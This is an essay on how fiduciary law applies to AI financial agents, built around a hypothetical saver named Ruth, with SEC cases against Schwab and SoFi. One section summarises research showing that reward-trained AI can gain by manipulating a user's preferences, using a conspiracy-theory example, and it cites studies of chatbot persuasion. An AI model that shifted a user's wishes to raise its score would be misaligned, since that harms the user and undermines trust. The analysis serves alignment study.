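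The more useful part of the SEC's standard requires an adviser to reasonably believe that its advice suits the client. If a firm's own records show that Ruth has lost her second income, the firm can't reasonably rely on that income to believe that 90 percent stocks suits her. To meet this requirement with an AI agent, the firm would need evidence that new facts change the agent's actions as well as its stored information.

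### Asking her or inferring the change

The agent could infer what the divorce means and adjust the portfolio, or it could ask Ruth first. Inferring doesn't interrupt her and works even if she never replies, but current models aren't reliable enough to make large changes this way. On the HorizonBench questions where the life event was the only evidence of a change, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.2 percent and Gemini 4 Argon scored 51.4 percent.

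Inferring that a user has changed can also be intrusive. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test of personal assistants, includes divorce among 15 sensitive events and fails an assistant that needlessly reveals private information. If Ruth's agent suddenly sold a large part of her stocks and cited her marriage, she might reasonably object even if the new portfolio suited her better.

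Asking the user avoids most of these errors, but the agent must first notice that it has something to ask about. Chao and colleagues built a memory system, CUPMem, that checks each new fact against related old ones and can mark an entry "unknown" when the old value is no longer safe to use. That would be a natural time to ask. The system raised GPT-4o mini's score on their test from 8.7 to 68 percent, mostly by recognizing outdated beliefs and rejecting requests that relied on them. On ordinary requests, it scored only 32 to 43 percent.

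Questions also burden users, who differ in how many they will put up with. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated four users over four months, each with preferences about matters such as when an agent should ask before acting. When a preference changed, agents with the best memory system chose correctly both before and after the change only 25.4 percent of the time, compared with 11.2 percent for agents with no memory. Such an agent could keep asking Ruth for confirmation long after she had told it to stop.

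The agent also has to act on her answer. GPT-6 Astra got about half of the HorizonBench questions wrong even after the user had stated the change outright. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, agents chose correctly before and after a change 98 percent of the time when the researchers put the current preference in their instructions. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a confirmed answer belongs in the profile the agent reads before each decision. The old answer should move to an archive. *When Context Changes* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, returned to an old preference more often when a reminder that the preference was out of date appeared close to the question. The rate rose from 14.8 to 36.7 percent, although GPT-4o never made this mistake.

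An agent should decide whether to ask or infer based on how much harm a mistake would do. It can infer that a user now wants shorter replies, because she can easily correct it. With Ruth's savings, it should ask, which takes her a minute. Wrongly cutting her stocks would cost her some expected growth, while wrongly leaving them at 90 percent could leave her without enough to live on if she lost her job in a crash.

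Ruth's agent can combine the two methods. It can stop counting on a second income as soon as she mentions the divorce, because that follows from what she said. It should then ask how much she needs in reserve and whether she still wants to take as much risk, because the divorce doesn't answer either question. Until she replies, it can hold her new deposits in cash. On a deposit of $500, a month's delay would cost her about $2 in expected growth.

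## Whose wishes count when a person changes

Ruth's divorce changed how much she could afford to lose, but she still wanted the account to give her a secure retirement. Once her agent noticed the divorce and asked about it, it would know what to do from her answers. Other changes are harder because what the principal wants now conflicts with what she wanted before. An agent can then know everything relevant about her and still have no obvious course of action.

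### Five kinds of change

When a client gives a new instruction, she may have learned something, her circumstances, mood or values may have changed, or she may have begun to lose the capacity to make decisions. Ruth goes through all five.

| What changed | Example | Would Ruth at 30 have agreed, if she had known the facts? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her information | She learns that her fund costs 0.80 percent a year and a near-identical one costs 0.03 | Yes | Switch funds |
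| Her circumstances | She divorces at 45 | Yes | Check the new facts, then act on them |
| Her mood | She panics in the crash at 38 | Probably not, and Ruth at 40 may not either | Ask what is behind the request, and offer a smaller step |
| Her values | She rejects interest at 52 | No | Confirm that she means it, then follow it |
| Her capacity | She begins to decline at 79 | Unclear, because she may not understand her own instruction | Bring in someone she chose earlier |

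When Ruth at 30 would have agreed with the new instruction, her aims are the same and only the means have changed, so an agent that follows it serves both versions of her. Her religious change is the one case in the table where two competent versions of the same person disagree about what matters. Ruth at 30 could hear every argument that persuaded her at 52 and still want the bond funds.

Changes don't always fit one row. The Italian investors whom Guiso and colleagues surveyed were still fearful in June 2009, long after most moods would have passed. A religious change may begin with new information about what a text says. Mixing up the last two rows is especially dangerous. A firm that mistakes a change of values for confusion overrides a competent adult, and one that makes the opposite mistake may help a stranger empty a client's account.

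### Adopting another person's ends

The SEC's 2019 interpretation says that an adviser's fiduciary duty requires it "to adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends". The phrase comes from Arthur Laby's *The Fiduciary Obligation as the Adoption of Ends* (2008), an argument against legal scholars who regard fiduciary duties as default contract terms. On their view, the duties are whatever the two sides would have agreed to if bargaining cost nothing, and the two sides can renegotiate them. Laby accepts that many fiduciary duties work like this but argues that nobody can bargain away the core duty, which is to adopt the principal's ends.

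Laby takes the idea from Immanuel Kant, who distinguished perfect duties, which mostly prohibit particular acts, from imperfect duties, which require a person to pursue some end without specifying how. A roofer is finished when the roof is sound, but a fiduciary makes open-ended decisions over time, and the possibilities are too many for the principal to list in advance. The fiduciary therefore has to learn the principal's purposes and judge each decision by them.

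That leaves open whether the adviser should adopt the ends Ruth had at 30 or the ones she has now. Laby's account partly answers this with a rule from the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law. An agent must interpret an instruction by inferring what the principal wants, given the facts the agent knows when it acts. If Ruth's instruction at 30 was to hold 90 percent in stocks, an agent that knows about her divorce can't simply apply it when she is 45.

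Under the rule, the principal's present wishes count. This works well for new information and changed circumstances, and it also favors Ruth's new values over her old ones. The rule is less useful when a mood or a loss of capacity means that her present request may not express what she wants. It also assumes that her ends are her own. Laby observes that a fiduciary gains power over the principal's affairs, and an AI agent that talks to her every day for decades might gain some power over her wishes too.

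### How an AI system could gain from changing its user

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues from four premises that this could become a problem even if nobody intends it.

1. People's preferences change. A user called Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger.
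2. AI systems can influence those changes. An assistant might find that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well.
3. Standard training methods maximize a reward function that developers treat as fixed. The feedback behind it comes from a person at some particular moment, so the method favors that moment's wishes even if nobody chose it for that purpose.
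4. When a system can raise its score by changing the person who does the scoring, the highest-scoring behavior may include changing her.

These methods can therefore reward influence the user would not have wanted. The first two premises are hard to deny, and the third describes common practice. The weakest step is from the fourth premise to real systems, because that premise concerns which behavior would score highest, and a trained system may never discover it. Carroll and colleagues point to flattery by chatbots and clickbait in recommendation feeds as existing behavior that fits the argument.

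Their formal model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that acts step by step. In the standard version, the agent in state *s* takes an action *a*, moves to a new state *s*′ with some probability, and collects a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind and give each θ its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>. An action can now change the person as well as the world:

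probability of (*s*′, θ′) given (*s*, θ, *a*)

The person's preferences at any time can be used to judge any action, including actions taken when her preferences were different. "The highest total reward" therefore has no meaning until somebody decides which preferences, θ, to use for judging the action at each step.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, θ covers a person's beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences. They think a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in what a person wants, but they doubt that methods that learn from feedback can separate the two. As a result, panic, conversion and dementia can all appear in the model as the same kind of change.

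### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one of their examples, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes a believer. If it does nothing, he stays in his natural state or returns to it. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a believer, he scores being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. The totals over three rounds, with Bob starting in his natural state, are as follows:

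| Who judges | Conspiracy theories in all three rounds | Nothing in all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Bob as he is in each round | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

The AI's actions in the middle column are the same in every row. Whether they are the worst or the best choice depends only on which Bob judges them.

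Most people would side with Bob's original self. Carroll and colleagues then tell a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge when she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would side with her later self. Because the mathematics is identical, no formula that uses only these numbers can give the intuitively right answer in both stories.

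One could object that the model leaves out facts that matter, such as whether the AI deceived Bob or whether Diana had asked for nudges. Carroll and colleagues partly agree. Their model can't directly represent a person's wishes about how their own wishes should change, and they suggest adding these. But they doubt that anyone could collect all the morally relevant facts for every situation a general assistant would face.

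### Eight ways to choose, and what is wrong with each

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts.

| Rule | Whose judgment counts | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to turn her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The objections of her earlier selves count for nothing, so there is even more to gain from changing her |
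| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in her old wishes, or lead her into a life she comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the AI | It gives up on helping her grow beyond that, and harmful influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI leaves her development unchanged | It may rule out almost everything useful |
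| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | The AI is less capable, and some harmful influence pays immediately |
| Privileged reward | One version that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose the version, and serving it can still change her for the worse |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the AI | Often only doing nothing passes |

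Initial reward can make a person miserable, even though it sounds safest because an AI that serves only the original wishes seems to have no reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would be miserable as one. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it.

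Shortening the AI's planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. In Bob's case, influence brings a gain only from the third round, so an AI that planned two rounds ahead would leave him alone. But a short-sighted system would choose clickbait, because it wins a click now and loses the user's trust only later.

Carroll and colleagues propose their own method, ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. The AI first discards any policy that some version of the person would rate below doing nothing. From the rest, it picks a policy to which no alternative is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Bob's two versions disagree completely, so only inaction remains after the first step.

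Each of these faults comes from a toy example, which shows that a rule can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also rated the behavior each rule recommends across five such examples, though they stress that the ratings are judgment calls. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD never recommended anything the researchers considered clearly undesirable, mostly because these two rules recommended inaction. Inaction is a reasonable default for a system that might show someone conspiracy theories, but much less reasonable for one that already manages her savings, since leaving Ruth at 90 percent stocks after her divorce would also be a decision with consequences.

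### Roles, limits and averages

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether AI should be aligned with preferences at all. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences shift with time and context. It concludes that an AI with a narrow task should meet the standards of that task, and a general assistant should match the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected would have to negotiate what that ideal includes.

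Fiduciary law is a working example of such a standard. It tells advisers how to behave in their role, and regulators and courts have spent decades filling in the details. But moving from preferences to roles only changes the question about Alice to what a good assistant would do, and does not settle it. A good assistant might remind her of her earlier request and then order the burger, or it might hold her to her word, and people who agree that assistants should be good could still disagree about which is better.

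Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the claim that interaction with an AI system will inevitably shape what people want, so the task is to govern that influence. They describe preferences in layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. An AI should try to improve the person's well-being within five constraints:

- It should not set the layers against each other, for example by feeding a want that undermines a value.
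- The person should approve of the whole path when she looks back on it.
- The AI's influence on her preferences should stay within a limit.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on influence has two parts:

Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every time *t*

Δ(*t*) is the distance between the preferences the person is expected to have at time *t* with the AI and those she would have under a baseline such as minimal intervention. *B* caps the sum of these distances over the whole period. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far her preferences can be from the baseline, however slowly they got there.

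The sum also gives odd results over decades. Suppose an agent shifts Ruth's preferred stock share by 1 percentage point and the effect lasts 50 years. Counted monthly, that shift uses 600 units of the budget, while a 20-point shift that lasts six months uses only 120. A small, lasting influence may be worse than a large, brief one, but a budget designed for a few months of conversation would rule out almost any permanent influence, including good financial education.

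Requiring her to approve in retrospect has the same weakness as final reward, since an AI could produce a person who approves. The limit on influence is there partly to prevent this. A simpler problem with a lifelong relationship is the timing of that judgment. Ruth's story ends at 82, three years after she begins to lose capacity, so if she looks back at the end of the account, she would be judging when she is least able to. Kanwal and Tran mention approval over a longer window as an alternative, which would be better here. They leave the thresholds and the baseline open, and acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is wrong where existing preferences already do harm, as in addiction.

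The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) takes a different approach to the same conflict. A person who expects her values to change should treat her past, present and future selves a little like members of a group. She gives each a weight and chooses the option with the highest weighted average:

value of an option = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

Here *U*ᵢ is how good self *i* considers the option, and the weights add up to 1. No self has a veto, which avoids the paralysis of ParetoUD, but a strong objection from one self can still outweigh a mild preference in another.

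One objection is that the average needs a common scale. Ruth at 30 and Ruth at 52 might each rate something 10 out of 10 without caring about it equally, and Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers dispute whether comparing how much they care makes sense. Another objection is that somebody has to set the weights. Pettigrew wrote about people choosing for themselves, so an adviser would have to guess the weights or ask for them.

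The most important objection for AI is that the system's choice can determine which selves exist. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories for three rounds, the selves who live through those rounds are one natural Bob and two believers. They rate the whole sequence at −300, 300 and 300. With equal weights the average is 100, well above the 30 for leaving him alone, so a system that maximizes the average would convert him. Natural Bob would need more than 45 percent of the weight to prevent this. The system could give less weight to selves produced by manipulation, but someone would first have to decide what counts as manipulation.

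### How far chatbots can move people

All these proposals are more urgent if AI systems can change what people want, and the best evidence so far concerns political opinion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the humans chose their issues and prepared in advance. The advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached human experts could match it.

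Slow, covert influence is closer to the worry about long-running agents. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

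The two results are consistent if AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information, because a chatbot that waits for a topic to come up can't supply much. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that the large effects measured in studies have appeared in the real world.

The eight-week trial is good evidence that a chatbot cannot greatly change someone's opinions without their noticing in a couple of months. It is much weaker evidence about decades, because the long-run effect depends on how much of each shift lasts. Suppose every eight weeks adds 1 point. If half of the accumulated shift remains after the next eight weeks, the total never exceeds 2 points. If 90 percent remains, the total approaches 10 points and gets most of the way there in three years. If all of it remained, opinion would move by more than 100 points in 16 years, which is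 impossible, so the effect must level off. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports effects that persisted for up to 21 days after a conversation, which is too short to distinguish between these possibilities.

Financial advice also differs from politics in ways that probably make clients easier to influence. Velez and colleagues argue that experiments overstate the danger because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. But a client who asks her agent whether to hold more stocks has started such a conversation herself. So the 21-point figure may be the more relevant of the two for advisers, especially if the firm profits from one of the answers. An agent that manages her money can also influence her without arguing, since people get used to whatever their account holds.

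### What the law does instead

American law has no general theory of changing selves, but it does have working rules for several of the cases.

While a client has capacity, her current instructions normally prevail. She can change them or dismiss her adviser, and under the common law of agency she can usually withdraw an agent's authority even if she once promised not to. So if Alice wants the burger, the law would tend to favor her current wish. An adviser can warn a client, ask her to reconsider or decline to continue, but it can't keep managing her money according to wishes she has withdrawn. The drawback is that the law also protects a panicking client's right to sell, even though her answers about risk may reflect market sentiment more than her true risk aversion.

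Her loss of capacity reverses the order. Traditionally, a person's loss of capacity ended her agent's authority, which left her without help when she most needed it. States responded by creating the durable power of attorney, which lets a person name an agent whose authority continues after she loses capacity. The modern Restatement also softens the old rule, so that an agent's authority ends only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found that the person lacks capacity.

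The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many states have adopted, requires the person named in a power of attorney to follow what they know of the principal's reasonable expectations, and otherwise to act in her best interest. Her present wishes therefore come first while she can form them, then her earlier wishes, and only after that somebody else's view of what is good for her.

People rarely lose capacity in one day, and two FINRA rules for brokers cover the period when a firm has suspicions but no court order. Rule 4512 requires a firm to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact, an adult it may contact about matters such as the customer's health or possible exploitation. The trusted contact gets no power over the account. Rule 2165 lets a firm temporarily hold a payment or a trade if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting a customer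 who is 65 or older, or a younger adult whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The first hold can last up to 15 business days, and the firm can extend it in some circumstances.

Rule 2165 permits a hold but doesn't require one. It covers exploitation but not poor judgment, so it doesn't apply when a confused customer gives money to a genuine charity twice. Both rules apply to brokers, so a robo-adviser benefits from them mainly through the brokerage that holds its clients' accounts. Advisers depend more on state laws, which vary.

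A target-date fund adjusts an investor's holdings as she ages, on a schedule set in advance. She picks a fund named for the year she expects to retire, and its manager follows a published glide path from stocks into bonds. A typical fund might hold 90 percent in stocks 25 years before retirement and about 50 percent at retirement. The investor decides once, at 30, how her money will be invested when she is older and may want something different.

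This works because the schedule depends on age, which nobody can misreport or influence, and because she can leave the plan at any time, though inertia will probably keep her in it as she ages. Once she loses capacity, however, she can no longer decide to leave, and the plan continues until someone with authority over her affairs intervenes.

### Ruth at 52

Suppose Ruth is 52 and has $72,000 in stocks and $48,000 in bond funds. She tells her agent that she can no longer accept interest.

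Her circumstances haven't changed, and she isn't acting out of fear of the market. The agent had no part in her religious change either, so under rules that compare her with the person she would have become without the AI, her current instructions clearly prevail. A firm that relies on Rule 3a-4 must also let clients put reasonable restrictions on their accounts. The agent should confirm that she means the instruction as a standing rule, then follow it. It doesn't need to make her wait, because she can buy bond funds again if she changes her mind.

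ParetoUD would give a different result. Suppose Ruth's bonds yield 4 percent and the only alternative she accepts is an account that pays nothing, so moving the money costs her $1,920 a year. Ruth at 30 cared only about returns and would object, so if doing nothing means keeping the bonds, the move fails the test. Her past self could then veto her present religious practice. Initial reward gives the same result for the same reason. Pettigrew's average would probably favor the present Ruth, because her objection to the bonds is strong and her younger self's loss is modest.

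Obeying the instruction literally could still fail her. A program that removed the bond funds and spread the money over the remaining funds would put her entirely in stocks, and a crash that halved stock prices would cost her $60,000 instead of $36,000. She objected to interest and never asked for more risk. An agent that has adopted her goals would look for another investment that limits risk as the bonds did, and tell her what it costs. It would also ask how far her rule extends, since her stock funds own shares in banks, which earn interest.

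### Ruth at 79

By 79, Ruth has $200,000 and lives partly on withdrawals of $1,500 a month. One month she requests the same $1,500 three times. She gives a time horizon of 30 years on her yearly questionnaire. Then she asks to send $40,000 to a man she met online.

The repeated requests may come from forgetfulness or a large dental bill. There is no sign of an exploiter, so Rule 2165 doesn't help. The agent can ask her about the requests, and if her answers make little sense, a person at the firm can call her and then her trusted contact. The agent shouldn't decide that she has lost capacity. People can lose the ability to manage investments while they can still choose how to spend $1,500. A program that could declare its client incompetent could also easily use that power to ignore instructions it disagreed with.

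The $40,000 payment is a clearer case. Ruth is old enough for Rule 2165 to cover her, and sending that much to someone she recently met online, together with the other signs, could well support a reasonable belief that he is exploiting her. The brokerage can hold the payment while it investigates. If she never named a trusted contact, the brokerage will have fewer people to ask.

Suppose Ruth signed a durable power of attorney at 66, naming her niece. When Ruth can no longer manage her interest-free account, the niece takes over and notices that bonds would pay more. If the niece knows about Ruth's religious rule, she should follow it, because Ruth's known expectations come before anyone else's view of her best interest. If Ruth told only her AI agent about the rule, the niece can follow it only if the agent recorded it where she will see it.

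At 81, Ruth tells the agent that she is worried about her money and wants "safe bonds, like my father had". She has forgotten her objection to interest. Buying the bonds would break a commitment she made with full capacity and kept for 29 years, but citing the old rule to her would not ease her fear. She wants safety, which she had nothing against when she gave up interest at 52. The niece can move some of the remaining stock money into the interest-free account, which Ruth could accept both as she was at 52 and as she is at 81. The requirement that no version of Ruth be worse off is too strict to decide every case, but it is a good way to look for options before choosing between versions of her.

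Ruth could have made this easier at 66 by leaving instructions for her own decline, much as a target-date fund schedules changes to its investments as the investor ages. She might have told the agent to keep paying $1,500 a month, keep the rule against interest, add no risk, and send nothing to a new recipient without her niece's approval. She would also have had to say who decides when those instructions take effect, and whether she could still cancel them on a day when she was thinking clearly.

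## Loyalty and conflicts of interest built into software

Ruth's instructions for her decline are useful only if whoever carries them out is acting for her. The duty of loyalty exists because an adviser can know exactly what she wants, keep up with every change in her life, and still steer her money towards whatever pays the adviser most.

### How loyalty differs from care

In its 2019 interpretation, the SEC says that under the duty of loyalty, an adviser must not put its own interest ahead of the client's. The adviser must tell the client all the material facts about their relationship, and must either eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. A conflict is anything that might incline the adviser to give advice that isn't disinterested.

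Advice can lack either loyalty or competence without lacking the other. Suppose an adviser puts Ruth in a cheap index fund that suits her, but chooses it over an equally good one because the fund's manager secretly pays the adviser. The advice is competent but disloyal. A planner on a flat fee who puts a client's house deposit into stocks two years before the client needs it gives incompetent advice, but it is still loyal because the planner has nothing to gain from the mistake.

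Better questionnaires and more capable AI models can make advice more competent, but they don't remove conflicts of interest. A more capable model could make a conflict worse, because it would be better at finding choices that make money for its maker and that the client won't notice.

The duty allows an adviser to be paid. In 2018 the SEC proposed wording that said an adviser must put its client's interest "first". A trade group objected that this differs from not subordinating the client's interest to the adviser's own, and the SEC went back to its older wording.

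### Bias that nobody intends

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). The firm mailed a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. On six occasions in 1960, it bought shares in a company, recommended them as a long-term investment, and sold its own shares at a profit when the price rose a few days later. It did not tell subscribers about these trades.

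The SEC asked for a court order making the firm disclose them. The lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to harm its subscribers or that any of them had lost money. The firm argued that its advice was honest, in the sense that it believed the shares were sound.

The Supreme Court ruled for the SEC, with one justice dissenting. It found that Congress had wanted to expose any conflict that might sway an adviser "consciously or unconsciously". A firm that profits from a brief jump in price may come to favor shares likely to jump, even if it sincerely believes it is choosing good long-term investments. The Court didn't think judges or regulators should have to work out an adviser's motives. Subscribers were entitled to know about the trades and judge the advice for themselves.

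This reasoning suits software well. A program has no motives, so the SEC can look instead at whether the firm gains more from one answer than from another, and at what the firm told its clients. Courts have since confirmed that negligence is enough to violate one of the main antifraud provisions of the Advisers Act, although another requires intent.

A conflict of interest can get into software in several ways. Someone can enter it as a setting, such as a minimum share of each portfolio to hold in cash. It can also come from limiting the options, since a program that chooses only among its owner's funds will never recommend a rival's. With machine learning, a conflict can arise without anyone choosing it. If a firm trains a system to maximize completed purchases, and its own products are the easiest to buy, the system may learn to favor them.

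### Removing a conflict or disclosing it

The Supreme Court required only disclosure. Some advisers had told the SEC before 1940 that a firm should never trade in shares its clients were interested in, but the Court said it didn't need to ban such trading.

Every way of paying an adviser creates a conflict of interest, so it would be impossible to remove them all. When Ruth withdrew $30,000 for her house, an adviser charging 0.25 percent of assets lost $75 a year in fees. An adviser paid per trade would have lost nothing but had a reason to trade too often.

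The SEC therefore accepts disclosure only if it is specific enough for the client to understand the conflict and decide whether to accept it. A firm can't write that it "may" have a conflict when it already has one. The firm doesn't have to check that each client understood, and a client can consent implicitly, for example by keeping her account open after receiving the disclosure. But the firm can't rely on her consent if it knew, or should have known, that she didn't understand.

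When a conflict is too complex to explain to an ordinary client, the adviser must eliminate it or reduce it until the adviser can explain it clearly. This requirement could matter a great deal for AI, because a firm that can't say how its model weighs the firm's own revenue can't explain the conflict to anyone.

Disclosure also doesn't excuse bad advice. Even if Ruth knowingly accepts a conflict, the advice must still be in her best interest.

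### Cash in Schwab's portfolios

Charles Schwab advertised its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients About Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the firm moved the cash in clients' portfolios to its affiliated bank, which lent it out. Schwab kept the difference between the interest on the loans and the interest it paid to clients, so it earned more when the portfolios held more cash.

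From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab said in its disclosures that the amount of cash came from a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". Schwab's own data showed that, under most market conditions, the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk. When the SEC announced the case, its enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said Schwab had actually based the amount on how much money it wanted to make.

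To see what holding extra cash can cost, suppose a client invests $50,000 for 20 years, with no further deposits or withdrawals. Her investments return 6 percent a year, cash pays 1 percent, and the software rebalances once a year. These figures are illustrative and don't come from the Schwab case.

| | 2 percent in cash | 10 percent in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly return on the whole account | 5.9% | 5.5% |
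| Balance after 20 years | $157,400 | $145,900 |

The extra cash costs her about $11,500. An openly charged fee of 0.25 percent a year, the median Morningstar found, would have cost her about $7,700 on the first account.

The extra cash is also an inefficient way to pay the firm. In the first year, it comes to $4,000 and costs the client $200 in expected return. If the bank earns 2.5 percentage points more on its loans than it pays her, it makes $100. She would be better off paying the firm $100 directly, but then she would see the charge.

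She gets some safety in return for part of her loss, because cash holds its value in a crash. If the extra cash had replaced bonds that returned only 3 percentage points more than cash, the cost over 20 years would be about $7,000. The SEC's finding about Schwab doesn't depend on this difference in risk, because it concerned returns for the same amount of risk.

Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients, without admitting or denying the findings. The total consisted of about $52 million in disgorged improper gains and interest, and a $135 million civil penalty. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads* (2022) reports that a federal judge had dismissed a class action by Schwab clients over the same product six days earlier.

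The settlement required an independent consultant to review Schwab's disclosures and advertising, but it didn't stop the firm from earning money on clients' cash. *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* includes a newer disclosure telling clients that the firm earns income from the cash and that this lowers performance "under certain market conditions". This is an improvement because clients can now learn that the conflict exists, though they still can't tell from the disclosure whether it will cost them $100 or $10,000.

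### SoFi's own funds

SoFi Wealth, the robo-adviser of the financial company SoFi, used clients' money to help launch its parent's products. On April 12, 2019, according to the SEC (2021), SoFi Wealth sold outside funds held in about 20,000 client accounts and put the money into two new exchange-traded funds that SoFi sponsored.

The firm hadn't told clients that it preferred SoFi's funds or had a financial interest in them. It also hadn't told them that the purchases would help market the SoFi brand, or that it planned to use their money for a large investment on the funds' second day of trading. That investment made the funds easier to trade and more attractive to other investors.

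SoFi Wealth had updated its disclosures two weeks before the switch. InvestmentNews' *SoFi fined $300,000 by SEC over proprietary fund sales* (2021) quotes the new text, which told clients that their portfolios "may include" SoFi funds. This wording described a possibility, although the firm's investment committee had already approved the two funds.

SoFi's new funds charged no fee for at least their first year, according to InvestmentNews' *Robo researcher claims SoFi trades triggered capital gains tax hit* (2019). A client who compared fees would have found nothing wrong, because SoFi's immediate gain was launching the funds. A fund's sponsor can also raise the fee later, when clients would have to pay tax on their gains if they left.

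SoFi Wealth also failed in its duty of care because it made the switch without considering taxes. The sales produced about $772,000 in short-term gains and $662,000 in long-term gains, according to InvestmentNews' report on the SEC's order. The gains averaged roughly $72 per account. At an assumed tax rate of 25 percent, the average client owed about $18, which is far too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

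InvestmentNews' *SoFi refunds investors for tax hit caused by proprietary ETFs* (2019) reports that SoFi credited clients for the taxes that September but maintained that the switch was in their long-term interest. Two years later, SoFi settled with the SEC for a $300,000 penalty, again without admitting or denying the findings.

### Does consent at 30 cover a conflict at 50?

Suppose Ruth's robo-adviser has no funds of its own when she signs up at 30. Its agreement states that it may one day invest her money in affiliated products. When she is 50, the firm launches a stock fund and wants to move her money into it.

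The SEC lets an adviser disclose that it "may" have a conflict if the conflict doesn't exist yet but could reasonably arise. Once the conflict becomes real, that disclosure isn't enough, and the firm's duty to keep clients informed of material facts requires it to tell the client. The Restatement of Agency, which the SEC cites, similarly limits consent. A principal can consent to a specific act, or to a type of act that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A sweeping release signed in advance is unlikely to be enforceable, because she couldn't have foreseen how the agent might use it.

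So the firm needs new consent, which the law makes fairly easy to get. The firm can send Ruth an updated brochure and, if she keeps the account, argue that she has consented. After 20 years of routine notices, she may not open the brochure.

She is also less free to refuse than she was at 30. Suppose her account is worth $100,000, including $30,000 of untaxed gains, and she can leave only by selling everything. At a tax rate of 15 percent, she would owe $4,500 now. She would owe much of that eventually, but paying it early costs her the growth on the money. If the new fund costs her an extra 0.1 percent a year, or $100, she might sensibly stay, even if she would never have chosen a firm with this conflict. An AI agent that had spent 20 years learning her habits would be even harder to replace.

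Some firms have done better than SoFi. InvestmentNews reported in 2019 that Fidelity Go and Wealthfront had also moved clients into their own funds, but had told them first. Advance notice gives the client time to object, although she still has to be the one to act.

A stricter rule would suit relationships that last for decades. It would require the firm to describe each new conflict separately and estimate its yearly cost in dollars. If Ruth didn't reply, the firm would leave her money where it was. The earlier argument for acting without her answer, that doing nothing might harm her, is very weak when the change benefits the firm and her existing fund is good.

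### Clauses that waive liability

The SEC doesn't let a firm avoid these problems by having Ruth sign away the duty. A contract can't state that the adviser isn't a fiduciary, waive all conflicts at once, or waive a specific obligation under the Advisers Act. These limits apply to sophisticated clients as well as ordinary ones.

A contract can limit the job, however, as M1's does by leaving out a client's wider finances. A firm can agree to manage only part of Ruth's affairs, but it can't reserve the right to manage that part disloyally. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because a firm could define the job so narrowly that little of the duty is left.

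Firms also use hedge clauses, which limit their liability. The SEC sees few circumstances, if any, in which an adviser could properly use such a clause to disclaim liability to a retail client for claims she can't waive. Adding a sentence that preserves her legal rights generally doesn't fix the problem, because she may still believe she has no claim and never ask a lawyer. In 2019 the SEC withdrew a 2007 staff letter on these clauses because some people had apparently read it as allowing more than it did.

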